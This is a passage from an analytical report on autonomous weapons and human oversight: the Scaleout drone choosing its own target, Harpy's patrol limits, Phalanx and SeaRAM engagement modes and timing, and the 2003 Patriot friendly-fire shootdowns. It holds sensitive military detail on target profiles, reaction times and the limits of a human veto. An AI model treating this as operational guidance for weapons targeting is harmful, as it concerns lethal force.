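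The fullest press account is InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026), which retells a TechRadar story. People set the mission's parameters and started the system. A pilot stood by with a continuous link to the drone but did not intervene. The drone detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and attacked it. The headline of the original story, Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026), adds that the drone relied on "a human-drawn map". It is unclear whether the map set the boundary for the attack or only helped the drone navigate.

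Scaleout's own article, *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), describes the ranking in general terms. The software scores each detected object on criteria that people can configure for the mission, then pursues the one with the highest score. It keeps recalculating the scores, so if a higher-priority object comes into view, the drone can switch to it without human approval. Users can therefore rank several types of target, and the one the drone pursues depends on what it finds.

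The two accounts are hard to reconcile. Scaleout names a different drone, the Airolit S1, and lists missile-launcher, command and radar vehicles as target types, but not an engineering vehicle. It also stresses the absence of a network connection, whereas the press describes a continuous link. The accounts may describe different flights at the same event. InternetUA notes that BAE Systems Bofors' own press release did not mention the strike.

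At most, the public evidence shows that a drone chose and hit a suitable vehicle on a test range. Scaleout does not say how many runs there were, how many wrong choices the drone made or how many civilian vehicles were present. It does report that heavy fog challenged its detection models and that unfamiliar environments and new classes of target degrade them. To address this, the company retrains the models on data from the field and sends new versions to the drones, which can take as little as a day, according to 24 Канал. Anyone writing a safety case would then have to explain why trials of an earlier version still count as evidence for the current one.

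### Reported use in combat

Russia may have used such software in an attack on 6 July 2026. A small winged drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, crashed into a wall, and the debris killed three civilians. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that Ukrainian investigators examined wreckage from this and other attacks and say they can prove that Russia lets artificial intelligence choose the final target. Ukraine is a party to the war, and the report does not show what limits, if any, the Russian crew had set. Because the deaths resulted from a crash, a perfect target profile would not have prevented them.

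Manufacturers are beginning to publish combat figures for AI-assisted weapons. Ryan Tseng, president of the American company Shield AI, claims in Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions* (2026) that munitions using its software hit their targets at least 75 per cent of the time in real conflicts. The published summary does not indicate whether people or the software chose those targets, so the claim is not evidence about how well software selects targets.

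### What limits of area, time and target type can do

Each limit deals with a different kind of mistake.

| Limit | Example | What it helps prevent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Harpy's waypoints, Brimstone's kill box | Attacks on similar objects elsewhere, such as friendly radars | Anything inside the area that fits the profile, including late arrivals |
| Time | A one-hour patrol instead of nine hours | Attacks after the situation has changed | Changes within the permitted hour |
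| Target type | Harpy's signal library, Brimstone's vehicle recognition | Attacks on objects that produce different sensor data | Lookalikes, and harm to people near a correctly identified target |

The chance of a false match depends on both the search area and the search time, because both determine how many objects the weapon examines. As an invented example, suppose a search area of 10 square kilometres contains 30 civilian vehicles, another 20 drive in every hour, and the software wrongly matches 1 per cent of them to its target profile. If the weapon examines each vehicle once and the errors are independent, a missile that searches the area in a single pass has a 26 per cent chance of at least one false match (1 − 0.99³⁰). A drone that stays for six hours and finds no real target examines 150 vehicles, which raises the chance to 78 per cent. Limiting the patrol to one hour reduces this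 to 39 per cent, and halving the area as well reduces it to 22 per cent. A better profile, with an error rate of 0.1 per cent, reduces it to 14 per cent even for the full six-hour patrol.

These calculations do not account for where a correctly identified radar is located. Suppose an enemy unit parks a military radar beside a hospital and switches it on while a Harpy is overhead. The radar's signal is in the library, so the attack is within the limit on target type. The seeker cannot detect the hospital, and Defense Update describes the burst above the antenna as a way to damage "surrounding facilities" too.

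Planners who know about the hospital can keep the patrol area well away from it. The waypoints determine where the drone flies, but it can detect radar signals from outside that area. Defense Update does not explain whether Harpy would ignore a matching radar just beyond the boundary. If it would not, planners need a wide margin between the patrol area and the hospital. They also may not know about a hospital that opened in a school building the day before.

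A time limit on the patrol makes the planners' information more likely to stay accurate. A radar on a lorry travelling at 40 kilometres an hour can move 20 kilometres in half an hour and 240 kilometres in six hours, so a short patrol gives it less opportunity to reach the hospital after the planners last checked. A short patrol does not help if the radar was already there and the planners missed it.

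A Harop operator could see the building on the video and call off the dive, but only with a working link, a wide enough view, and some sign that the building is a hospital. The operator would also have to weigh the expected harm to patients against the radar's military value, a judgement that matching a signal to a library does not include.

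## Phalanx, SeaRAM and automatic ship defence

A warship may have only half a minute between first detecting a missile and the impact. Navies therefore fit a close-in weapon system, a short-range defence against missiles and aircraft that have passed the ship's other defences. If the captain permits, the system runs the whole engagement by itself. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), an article from a US Navy research centre, describes a weapon built for "automated responses that exceed human reaction times".

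### How Phalanx carries out an engagement

Phalanx combines a six-barrelled 20-millimetre gun, two radar antennas and a computer on one mount. The original version worked without the ship's other sensors, but the Navy later linked many mounts to their ships' main combat systems, according to the National Research Council's *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001).

The search antenna measures an object's distance, bearing, height, course and speed. The computer counts the object as a threat if it meets three conditions. It must be approaching, its course must lead to the ship or it must still be able to turn and hit the ship, and its speed must lie between a minimum and a maximum, which the operator can adjust within limits.

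These tests make up Phalanx's target profile, and they describe only how an object moves. According to the usual public descriptions, the gun does not check for an IFF reply, so the friendly jet from the frigate example would fit the profile. Removing all aircraft from the profile would defeat part of the gun's purpose. *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, a section of the US Navy training manual *Fire Controlman, Volume 2* (2000), lists fast, low-flying aircraft among the targets that Phalanx engages automatically.

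Once an object has passed the tests, the mount turns towards it and the second antenna tracks it much more precisely. According to public descriptions, this handover happens about 8 kilometres from the ship, and the gun starts firing when the target is about 2 kilometres away. It fires up to 75 rounds a second at a muzzle velocity of 1.1 kilometres a second. During the burst, the radar tracks both the target and the outgoing shells, and the computer adjusts the aim to close the gap between them. The designers also made the shells spread slightly to compensate for the remaining pointing error.

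The computer stops the gun when the radar track indicates a kill, then goes back to searching. This step can fail even after a successful hit. In a live-fire exercise on 13 October 1989, the Phalanx on USS El Paso hit a target drone, then fired again at the wreck as it fell. Some of the rounds struck the bridge of USS Iwo Jima and killed an officer.

Newer mounts, known as Block 1B, have an infrared camera. Raytheon, the manufacturer, says operators can use the newer control stations to track and identify a target visually before the gun engages. The camera gives operators some evidence that does not come from the radar. It is most useful against boats and helicopters, which are slow enough for a person to examine.

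### SeaRAM and the Ship Self-Defense System

SeaRAM keeps the radar and camera of Phalanx but replaces the gun with a launcher for 11 Rolling Airframe Missiles. It detects, evaluates, tracks and engages threats automatically, and assesses the result, according to the US Navy's *SeaRAM Close-In Weapon System (CIWS) Anti-Ship Missile Defense System* (2021). The Navy keeps SeaRAM's range classified, but Kunstmann confirms that it is longer than the gun's.

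Unlike a shell, the Rolling Airframe Missile has its own seeker. The original version, which the National Research Council described as fire-and-forget, homed first on the incoming missile's radio emissions and then on its heat. The council listed a radio link to the missile only as a possible upgrade, so a crew that noticed a mistake after launching the original version could not correct it.

The Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS) is software that coordinates the weapons on US ships without Aegis, the air-defence system of American cruisers and destroyers. It merges radar detections, intercepted radio emissions and identification friend-or-foe (IFF) replies into one track for each object, ranks the threats and assigns weapons to them. At one setting, it displays "recommend engage" and an operator decides whether to engage. In automatic mode, it can fire guns and missiles, jam the attacker's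 radar and launch decoys by itself.

SSDS identifies objects from more evidence than Phalanx does alone, and the IFF reply is the most valuable addition. But according to the training manual, SSDS is not meant to make any single sensor or weapon perform better. Coordination also makes a wrong identification more serious, because one mislabelled track can now set off several weapons.

### What the crew does in each mode

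Operators control Phalanx from a panel near the gun or from the ship's combat information centre, the room where the crew follows the battle on screens. The most important feature of a mode is what happens if the operators do nothing.

| Setting | What the machine does | What the crew does | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx on standby | Stays ready without engaging | Decides when to leave standby | No shot |
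| Phalanx in manual mode | Searches, tracks, evaluates and displays "recommend fire" | Fires the gun | No shot |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Does all of this, then fires and assesses the result | Watches, and can override | The gun fires |
| SSDS as a decision aid | Ranks threats and recommends a weapon and a moment | Orders the engagement | No shot |
| SSDS in automatic mode | Fires weapons, jams and launches decoys | Watches | The weapons fire |

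As with the frigate's launcher, one switch turns Phalanx from a semi-autonomous weapon into an operator-supervised one.

FAS's *Gunnery Officer*, the text of a Navy course, lists three of the standard orders for restraining a naval gun. "Hold fire" means that nobody may open fire and that anyone already firing must stop. "Check fire" interrupts the shooting but keeps the aiming solution so that the gun can resume at once, and "cease fire" discards the solution while tracking continues. These orders were written for human gunners, so with an automatic gun somebody has to carry them out by setting a switch. To release the weapon again, the captain can permit a single manual shot or order automatic mode, which permits every shot until further notice.

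A crew can also limit the directions in which a gun may fire. Every gun on a ship needs such limits so that it does not hit the ship's own masts. A captain with a friendly ship to port might also want to stop the gun firing on that side, although it would then leave that side undefended. Published descriptions of Phalanx give little detail about how crews set these limits in practice.

### How many seconds there are

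Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides a low missile until it is close. A radar can first detect the missile at a distance of about 4.12 × (√antenna height + √missile height) kilometres, with both heights in metres. The factor 4.12 allows for the slight bending of the waves in the atmosphere. For an antenna 20 metres above the sea and a missile at 5 metres, the distance is about 27.6 kilometres.

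A missile flying just below the speed of sound, at 300 metres a second, covers 27.5 kilometres in about 92 seconds. One flying at 850 metres a second, about two and a half times the speed of sound, takes about 32 seconds. The slower missile covers the last 1.5 kilometres in 5 seconds, and the faster one in less than 2.

The crew has less time than this, because the gun must fire before the missile arrives. Suppose Phalanx opens fire at 2 kilometres, and an operator needs 10 seconds to notice a new track, 15 to check it against IFF and the flight schedule, 10 to consult the captain and 5 to act on the answer. The total of 40 seconds is an invented estimate for an alert crew with one object on the screen.

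| Distance at first detection | Time to act at 300 m/s | What fits | Time to act at 850 m/s | What fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27.6 km | 85 s | All four steps, with 45 s to spare | 30 s | Noticing, checking and acting, without the captain |
| 15 km | 43 s | All four steps, barely | 15 s | Noticing and acting, without a check |
| 8 km | 20 s | Noticing and acting, with 5 s left for a check | 7 s | Nothing |

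Phalanx can fire two seconds after detecting a target if the crew sets it to, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996). It has time to spare even against the fast missile in the bottom row.

The figures in the top row are optimistic because waves clutter the radar picture and the ship's longer-range missiles are normally fired first. The crew may turn to the close-in weapon only after those missiles have missed. According to the training manual, the time from detection to engagement is under a minute.

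A longer-range weapon gives the crew even less time to decide. The National Research Council's 2001 figures for the Rolling Airframe Missile include an interception at 5 kilometres after 10 seconds of flight. To intercept at that range, SeaRAM must launch when the slower missile is still 8 kilometres away and the faster one 13.5. The crew therefore has 65 seconds to decide after the slower missile crosses the horizon and 17 after the faster one does, compared with 85 and 30 for the gun. The longer range does give the ship a better chance of a second shot.

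If air resistance is ignored, the gun's shells fired when the target is 2 kilometres away meet the slower missile about 1.6 kilometres from the ship and the faster one about 1.1 kilometres from it. Both flights take less than a second and a half.

### What the tests found

The US Navy put SeaRAM on destroyers in active service before any operational testing, in which an independent team tests a weapon under realistic conditions. DOT&E sent Congress a classified report about this in December 2016 and published a summary. The Navy had run its own trials between December 2015 and March 2016, on a test ship off California and on the destroyer USS Porter off Spain. SeaRAM was not a formal acquisition programme and had no approved requirements, so DOT&E had approved none of the test plans and there was no agreed standard for the weapon to pass or fail.

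DOT&E concluded that SeaRAM had shown "some capability" against anti-ship cruise missiles, but that there was too little data to meaningfully quantify whether it could protect a destroyer. The Navy also lacked target drones that adequately imitated advanced missiles. DOT&E asked for better targets, more firings and a simulation of the destroyer's whole combat system, partly to find out whether the ship's other weapons interfere with SeaRAM.

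The manufacturer, Raytheon, gives a much more favourable account of such trials. In Shephard Media's *SeaRAM completes test shots*, it reported two successful firings from the test ship, one against two supersonic targets that arrived together and manoeuvred. Both accounts can be true. If the two firings were independent, their success is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true success rate as low as 22 per cent. Shephard Media also reported a trial at China Lake in California, where SeaRAM intercepted its target with a Phalanx nearby, much as the two would be placed on a destroyer. This third success raises the lower limit only to 37 per cent.

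Evidence for whole ships has also been slow to arrive. According to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Weapons Tester Faults Ship Self-Defense*, DOT&E found the Navy's integrated sensors and weapons better than separate ones, but the Navy had not managed to show that they were reliable. In its 2026 report, DOT&E still described the plan for testing the self-defence of the later Ford-class aircraft carriers in the future tense.

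As with Brimstone, the published results cover hits but not the rate of shots at the wrong object, such as a returning helicopter or another ship's decoys. Measuring that rate would require a different kind of trial, with many harmless objects near the ship and the weapon in automatic mode.

### USS Gravely and later combat

On 30 January 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely shot down a cruise missile that the Houthi movement had fired from Yemen into the Red Sea. A senior defence official confirmed to Navy Times that Phalanx had destroyed it (*A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*, 2024). The missile came within a nautical mile of the ship, a distance it would cover in about six seconds at 300 metres a second. Officials told CNN that US destroyers in the area had until then intercepted such missiles at eight miles or more (The War Zone, *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile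 Dangerously Close To Destroyer*), which leaves at least 43 seconds at the same speed.

The official would not explain why the longer-range weapons had not stopped the missile. US Central Command did not specify whether Gravely was the target, according to The Maritime Executive's *Houthi Missile Got Within a Mile of a U.S. Navy Destroyer* (2024). Public accounts also omit which mode Phalanx was in, so nobody outside the Navy can tell whether an officer or the computer fired. Automatic mode is the better guess given the six seconds, but an operator already waiting for "recommend fire" could have pressed the key in time.

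Raytheon credits the gun with saving more than 300 sailors and calls the shot Phalanx's first engagement at sea. One confirmed interception in 44 years of service shows that the gun can work against a real missile, but is too little evidence to estimate how often it would.

Fighting at sea has since become more intense, but confirmed Phalanx interceptions from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find in open sources. The destroyer USS Spruance destroyed 12 drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles during a 2026 deployment that included combat against Iran, according to *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* (Bahtic, 2026). Several of a destroyer's weapons could have done this, so the total is not evidence that Phalanx fired.

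### USS Jarrett hits USS Missouri

Phalanx had fired at sea in wartime before Gravely, but at the wrong target. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri was shelling Iraqi positions with the frigate USS Jarrett two to three miles away. Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of reflective material that confuses radar-guided missiles. Jarrett's Phalanx was in automatic mode and fired a short burst at the chaff, with Missouri behind it. The battleship's former executive officer estimated that four rounds hit the ship. One passed through the thin upper plating and a guest cabin, but nobody was hurt.

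This account comes from GulfLINK's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, part of a Pentagon investigation into Gulf War veterans' health. It places the burst during a real attack, when the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down an Iraqi missile. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it later that afternoon, after Gloucester had left. In this version, the crew of another British ship mistook smoke from a burning oil well for a missile and gave a warning. The chaff drifted between the two American ships, and Jarrett's gun had already been left in automatic mode.

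In both versions, Jarrett's system was in automatic mode, and neither mentions anyone aboard deciding to fire. The difference between them matters for supervision because automatic mode was easy to justify if a real missile was approaching, even though it led to the accident. If the alarm was false, the mode endangered the ships without any benefit.

GulfLINK writes that the gun "malfunctioned" but gives no cause. The gun may have had a fault, or the radar returns from the chaff may have satisfied its tests for a threat, in which case it worked as designed. An engineer could repair a fault, but if the gun worked as designed, preventing a repeat would require a different profile or a rule that ships warn one another before launching chaff. The War Zone reports that Missouri's own four Phalanx guns did not fire during the real attack, although the crew had switched them from standby to automatic.

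### Yugiri shoots down an American aircraft

On 4 June 1996, an American A-6E Intruder was towing a target past the Japanese destroyer Yugiri during an exercise about 1,500 miles west of Hawaii. The ship's crew was supposed to identify the aircraft, then find the target behind it and engage the target with Phalanx, but the gun hit the aircraft instead. Both aviators ejected, and a boat from Yugiri rescued them within minutes.

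Japanese officials at first suspected a mechanical fault and said that the gun should have been programmed so that it could not hit the aircraft. The inquiry instead blamed the gunnery officer, who had ordered fire before anyone contacted the aircraft to confirm its position, and the captain, who had failed to notice the mistake, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996).

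The mode Phalanx was in is less certain. National Security Journal's *The U.S. Navy's Last Line of Defense Is an Autonomous Gun* states that it was in manual control, but the article is a late, secondary account that cites no document, and its introduction presents the same accident as a danger of autonomy. An order to fire fits manual mode, but the order could also have been to switch to automatic while the aircraft was still in range. Either way, a person chose when to start the shooting.

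The difficulty of that choice depends on the length of the tow cable, which the two countries disputed. US officials put the target about 2.5 miles behind the aircraft, while a Japanese official spoke of a cable only 100 metres long, according to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*. At the Intruder's speed of 340 knots, or 175 metres a second, the longer cable would have put the target 23 seconds behind the aircraft, and the officer only had to wait. The shorter cable would have left a gap of about half a second, too brief for any human order to separate the two, so the exercise would have depended on the radar's ability to tell them apart.

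### Supervising a shot that is too fast to veto

If an operator sees Phalanx open fire on the wrong object and presses the override two seconds later, the gun will already have fired up to 150 rounds, and the first will have reached the object. The override can still prevent a second burst, which might have helped on USS El Paso.

The operator has to veto earlier, while the gun is tracking but before it fires. Many of the objects a crew would want to spare are slower than the ones it fears, which helps the operator somewhat. A fast missile takes 7 seconds to travel from the handover at 8 kilometres to the first shots at 2, but an aircraft flying as slowly as the Intruder takes 34. To use those 34 seconds, the operator must already know that a friendly aircraft is due from that direction. An operator who has to find out first will probably run out of time, and one who hesitates over every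 track will eventually veto a shot needed to save the ship.

A captain can still decide carefully when to switch on automatic mode and for how long. A time limit reduces the risk, as it does with a drone's patrol. Suppose, for illustration, that a friendly aircraft or a cloud of chaff meets the conditions for a threat once every 100 hours on average. The chance of at least one such encounter is then 21 per cent over a full day in automatic mode and 2 per cent over two hours. Each encounter may end in a shot unless somebody intervenes.

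Leaving automatic mode off is also risky. On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. The crew expected no attack and had left Phalanx on standby. Both missiles hit, killing 37 sailors. Captains therefore have reason to switch to automatic mode early, but the Missouri incident is a reason to locate every friendly ship and aircraft first.

The Pentagon's directive exempts this kind of operator-supervised ship defence from senior review. The term "operator-supervised" is accurate for the minutes and hours when officers can change the mode, warn friendly aircraft away or close a sector, but in the last 2 kilometres of a target's approach the operator can only watch. Longer-range missiles leave more time for a veto, though the crews of USS Vincennes and USS Gettysburg had that time and still ordered shots at aircraft that were no threat to them.

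## The Patriot friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army missile system that defends troops and bases against aircraft and short-range ballistic missiles. Each battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station with a crew. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The crew that hit the Tornado had about a minute to decide whether to fire. That is much longer than a Phalanx operator usually gets, but the crew had little information that could have shown them that the computer was wrong.

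### Automatic and semi-automatic modes

Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes its two operating modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the computer tracks and classifies objects but cannot fire until an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. As with Phalanx, the first mode is semi-autonomous and the second is operator-supervised. Unlike Phalanx operators, Patriot operators can also abort an interceptor in flight.

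Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Friendly aircraft don't fly that high, but many fly at the altitudes Patriot covers. When Patriot entered service in January 1984, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode.

That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to control each step. Hawley believes Patriot's apparent success against them made the Army complacent about the automatic mode. But a congressional panel concluded in 1992 that Patriots had downed no more than four of 47 Scuds, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005).

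### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

At 2.48 a.m. local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The pilot had just begun to descend and was at 17,938 feet. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF Board of Inquiry's findings, describes what happened next.

A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on its screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions much as Harpy does, was coming straight at the battery. The crew's equipment sent an IFF query and got no answer. The crew fired in self-defence, and the interceptor killed the pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and the navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams.

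The crew could fire, wait, or try to learn more by radio. The Board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had waited. But waiting would have been dangerous if the Tornado had been a real missile. The Board did not publish which mode the battery was in, but it found that the crew had a minute to decide and then launched, which suggests a person gave the order.

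The Board traced the mistake to several causes that reinforced one another:

1. The target profile was too broad. The computer's criteria covered the many kinds of anti-radiation missile in the world, and an aircraft descending towards the battery could satisfy them. The Board thought the criteria should have covered only the missiles Iraq was known to have.
2. The Tornado did not answer the encrypted IFF query, known as Mode 4. Its ground crew had checked the equipment before take-off, but the Board found no firm evidence that it had replied to any query during the whole mission. The likeliest explanation was a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit.
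3. The battery could not use Mode 1, a simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used, because nobody had loaded the codes.
4. The battery had no direct link to its battalion headquarters. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

The failed transponder also contributed to the wrong label, because the computer counted the lack of an IFF reply as one of the signs of a hostile missile. A crew that then took the missing reply as confirmation of the label would have counted the same evidence twice.

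The effect of the missing Mode 1 codes is harder to judge. The Board concluded that their absence made the accident more likely. But if the power failure disabled the Tornado's whole IFF system, the aircraft could not have answered in Mode 1 either. A link to headquarters would have been a safeguard less dependent on IFF, because someone there might have known that a pair of Tornados was due back.

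The Board found that the Tornado crew had followed the published speeds and heights. This contradicted an early report, repeated in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that the Tornado had missed the zone reserved for returning aircraft. The people who set those speeds and heights had not taken the positions of the Patriot batteries into account. Another procedure covered aircraft with a failed IFF, but a crew that did not know about the failure could not use it.

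US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the transponder. It found no negligence and concluded that the battery had followed its rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a Pentagon news story. The British Board agreed that the crew had obeyed the rules, but listed the rules among the causes because they did too little to protect a misidentified friendly aircraft.

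### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

Ten days later, two US Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala in central Iraq, returning to their aircraft carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported Central Command's summary. A Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and alerted an air-defence command centre, which also classified it as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and judged that the supposed missile was heading for the battery and the unit it was defending. The reports seemed to confirm one another, and the operators became "increasingly confident". The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the jet's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

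Hawley gives a different account of the launch. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, which let the computers stay in automatic mode but prevented any launch until somebody switched a launcher to ready. When the supposed missile appeared, the tactical director at the command centre ordered the batteries to switch their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare for a shot. The batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.

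Central Command's "order to launch" may simply describe the effect of that order. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* added that the inquiry had found violations of standard launch procedures but had published no details. If Hawley is right, a person took the last step before the shot without knowing it was the last. The standby rule was meant to give commanders a second look at each target, but it worked only if everyone remembered which mode the batteries were in.

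The accounts also disagree about what the radars detected. Central Command described a real aircraft that people had misidentified. Hawley describes a false track, later attributed to electromagnetic interference. In his version, the interceptor flew towards a ballistic missile that did not exist, switched on its own seeker and found the F/A-18, which happened to be nearby.

Theodore Postol, a weapons expert at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested to MIT Technology Review how such tracks might arise. A radar calculates an object's distance from the time its pulse takes to return. If it mistakes a neighbouring battery's pulse for an echo of its own, it calculates the wrong distance. A timing error of 100 microseconds moves the apparent object by 15 kilometres. Postol also argued that the interceptors' homing was faulty, because they had made large course corrections to reach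 aircraft far from the expected paths.

If this explanation is right, agreement between the two batteries was weak evidence of a real missile. Suppose, for illustration, that each battery reports a non-existent missile 1 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both will do so together only 0.01 per cent of the time. If the same interference causes both errors, the figure may be close to 1 per cent, and the second report adds almost no evidence.

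Hawley writes that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because there was enough evidence to abort the interceptors after launch. He considers this hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command decided against disciplinary action.

A third incident caused no casualties. A Patriot crew had left its system in automatic mode while it took cover, and the radar identified an American F-16 as an enemy, according to Government Executive. The F-16's pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired on it. Automatic mode is supervised only when someone is at the control station, and the station was empty.

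### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside experts that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and called its missile defence a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, destroying eight and probably the ninth. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles.

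With so many friendly flights, even a small error rate means that a large share of alarms are false. The table shows this for several invented error rates, assuming that the software recognises all nine real missiles and has one chance to misclassify each friendly flight.

| Friendly flights mistaken for missiles | Expected false alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 2% |
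| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 69% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 96% |

Software that correctly identifies 99.9 per cent of friendly flights would therefore be wrong in four out of five alarms. In a heavy missile attack with few friendly aircraft nearby, its alarms would almost always be right. Whether a crew should trust the symbol on the screen depends on how many friendly aircraft and missiles are in the sky, as well as on the quality of the software.

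Patriot batteries mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or one in 20,500. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was lower than this, testers would have needed about 61,000 friendly flights without a mistaken shot. A single flight could also give more than one chance for a mistake, because many of the roughly 60 batteries could detect the same aircraft. The Defense Science Board put the number of possible observations of friendly aircraft by Patriot batteries in the millions.

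No army can fly that many trials. In 2005 the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, wrote that evaluating a Patriot battalion requires simulators loaded with realistic types and numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. John Pike of the think tank GlobalSecurity.org told MIT Technology Review that the Army had never planned to operate so many batteries so close together. Testing one battery alone on a range would have given little warning of interference from the radars of neighbouring batteries.

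### How the Army trained crews to trust the software

The British Board found that the Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This suited the attack the designers had in mind, in which many missiles arrive at once and any hesitation lets one through. But in Iraq, the crews faced occasional missiles and a constant stream of friendly aircraft. Their training had covered generic threats and included too little on Iraq's weapons or on how to recognise a false alarm.

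Crews had also lost skills that might have helped them question the label. According to an Army briefing on lessons from the war, which Government Executive obtained, 12 years of training focused mainly on ballistic missiles had made operators worse at keeping track of everything else in the air. Hawley adds that the Army cut training time and the experience level of its crews after 1991, apparently assuming that a more automated system needs less expertise.

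He argues instead that an operator who rarely intervenes gets less practice but has to handle the strangest situations, which require the deepest knowledge of how the software works. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". After hours with nothing to do, an operator needs part of that minute to understand the situation, which makes automation bias more likely.

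Hawley doubts that training can fully solve this, because people are poor at monitoring for long periods. But he does not want to abolish the automatic mode, since a crew that checked every track could be overwhelmed by a large salvo of ballistic missiles. Crews therefore need to learn when to trust the software, which they can do only by practising on difficult cases, including ones where it is wrong.

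### The warnings before the war

The weakness of IFF was well known. The Defense Science Board noted that Mode 4 had performed poorly in many training exercises and was "puzzled" that nobody had won enough support to fix it permanently. According to the Army briefing, exercises in the region had shown that crews could positively identify too few aircraft. So many radars queried the aircraft at once that some transponders were overloaded.

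Philip Coyle, a former head of DOT&E, told Government Executive that joint tests in the early 1990s had revealed communication problems in identifying friendly aircraft. In an official 1995 report, he blamed these problems partly on the services' incompatible message formats and tracking methods.

Hawley had warned the Army in a 1992 paper that applied existing research on automation to air defence. He urged caution with the automatic mode, without success. He reports that one of the Army's investigators later told him the paper had predicted everything that happened in 2003. This is Hawley's own account, and he could not have predicted when or how often accidents would happen. But he also writes that operational tests before the war had produced some of the same kinds of incident.

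These findings should have changed how Patriot classified objects. If friendly aircraft often fail to reply to IFF queries, software that treats a missing reply as a sign of an enemy will misclassify more of them than its designers expected. An engineer writing a safety case would have to count the exercise results as evidence against the system's safety. But the exercises tested IFF, and the classification criteria were part of Patriot, so a review of either one alone could easily have missed the connection.

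### What changed

The fastest change was to the chain of command. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the US Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without approval from its own controllers. By Hawley's account, this practically removed Patriot from the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to request approval. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the defended areas, so nobody found out how much the restriction would have weakened the defence. The Air Force still held the authority to approve shots in 2017.

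The British Board made 12 recommendations, including closer coordination between airspace planners and users, and research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail. The head of RAF Strike Command added that every aircraft should have its IFF checked by radio after take-off, and that the cockpit warning should cover every type of failure. The Ministry of Defence reported in May 2004 that this work was under way.

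The Defense Science Board recommended repairing Mode 4, giving returning aircraft safe corridors and connecting the air-defence systems better. It also wanted operators to have more control over Patriot's main actions, which would require new software, displays and training. The Army briefing urged that "every effort must be made to avoid autonomous fire units". Government Executive took this as advice against automatic mode, but the briefing may have meant batteries operating without their headquarters, which is how the British Board used "autonomous". The crew of such a battery can still approve every shot by hand.

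The most detailed public evidence about the results comes from Hawley. He writes that by 2017 the Army had accepted that the system could be wrong and added oversight to the system's firing decisions. Training now included incidents like those of 2003 and taught crews how to query the computer's classification. But courses were not much longer, and the Army still moved operators to other jobs before they became fully proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script.

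Hawley gives no error rate from those tests, so readers cannot tell from his account how much safer Patriot has become. The official evidence is also thin. The Defense Science Board published only a summary of its classified report, and Central Command took more than 20 months to release its F/A-18 findings. According to the *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report*, Britain's Tornado inquiry took 12 months, partly because the United States supplied technical data in a format that British systems could not easily use.

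### Later shootdowns and the war with Iran

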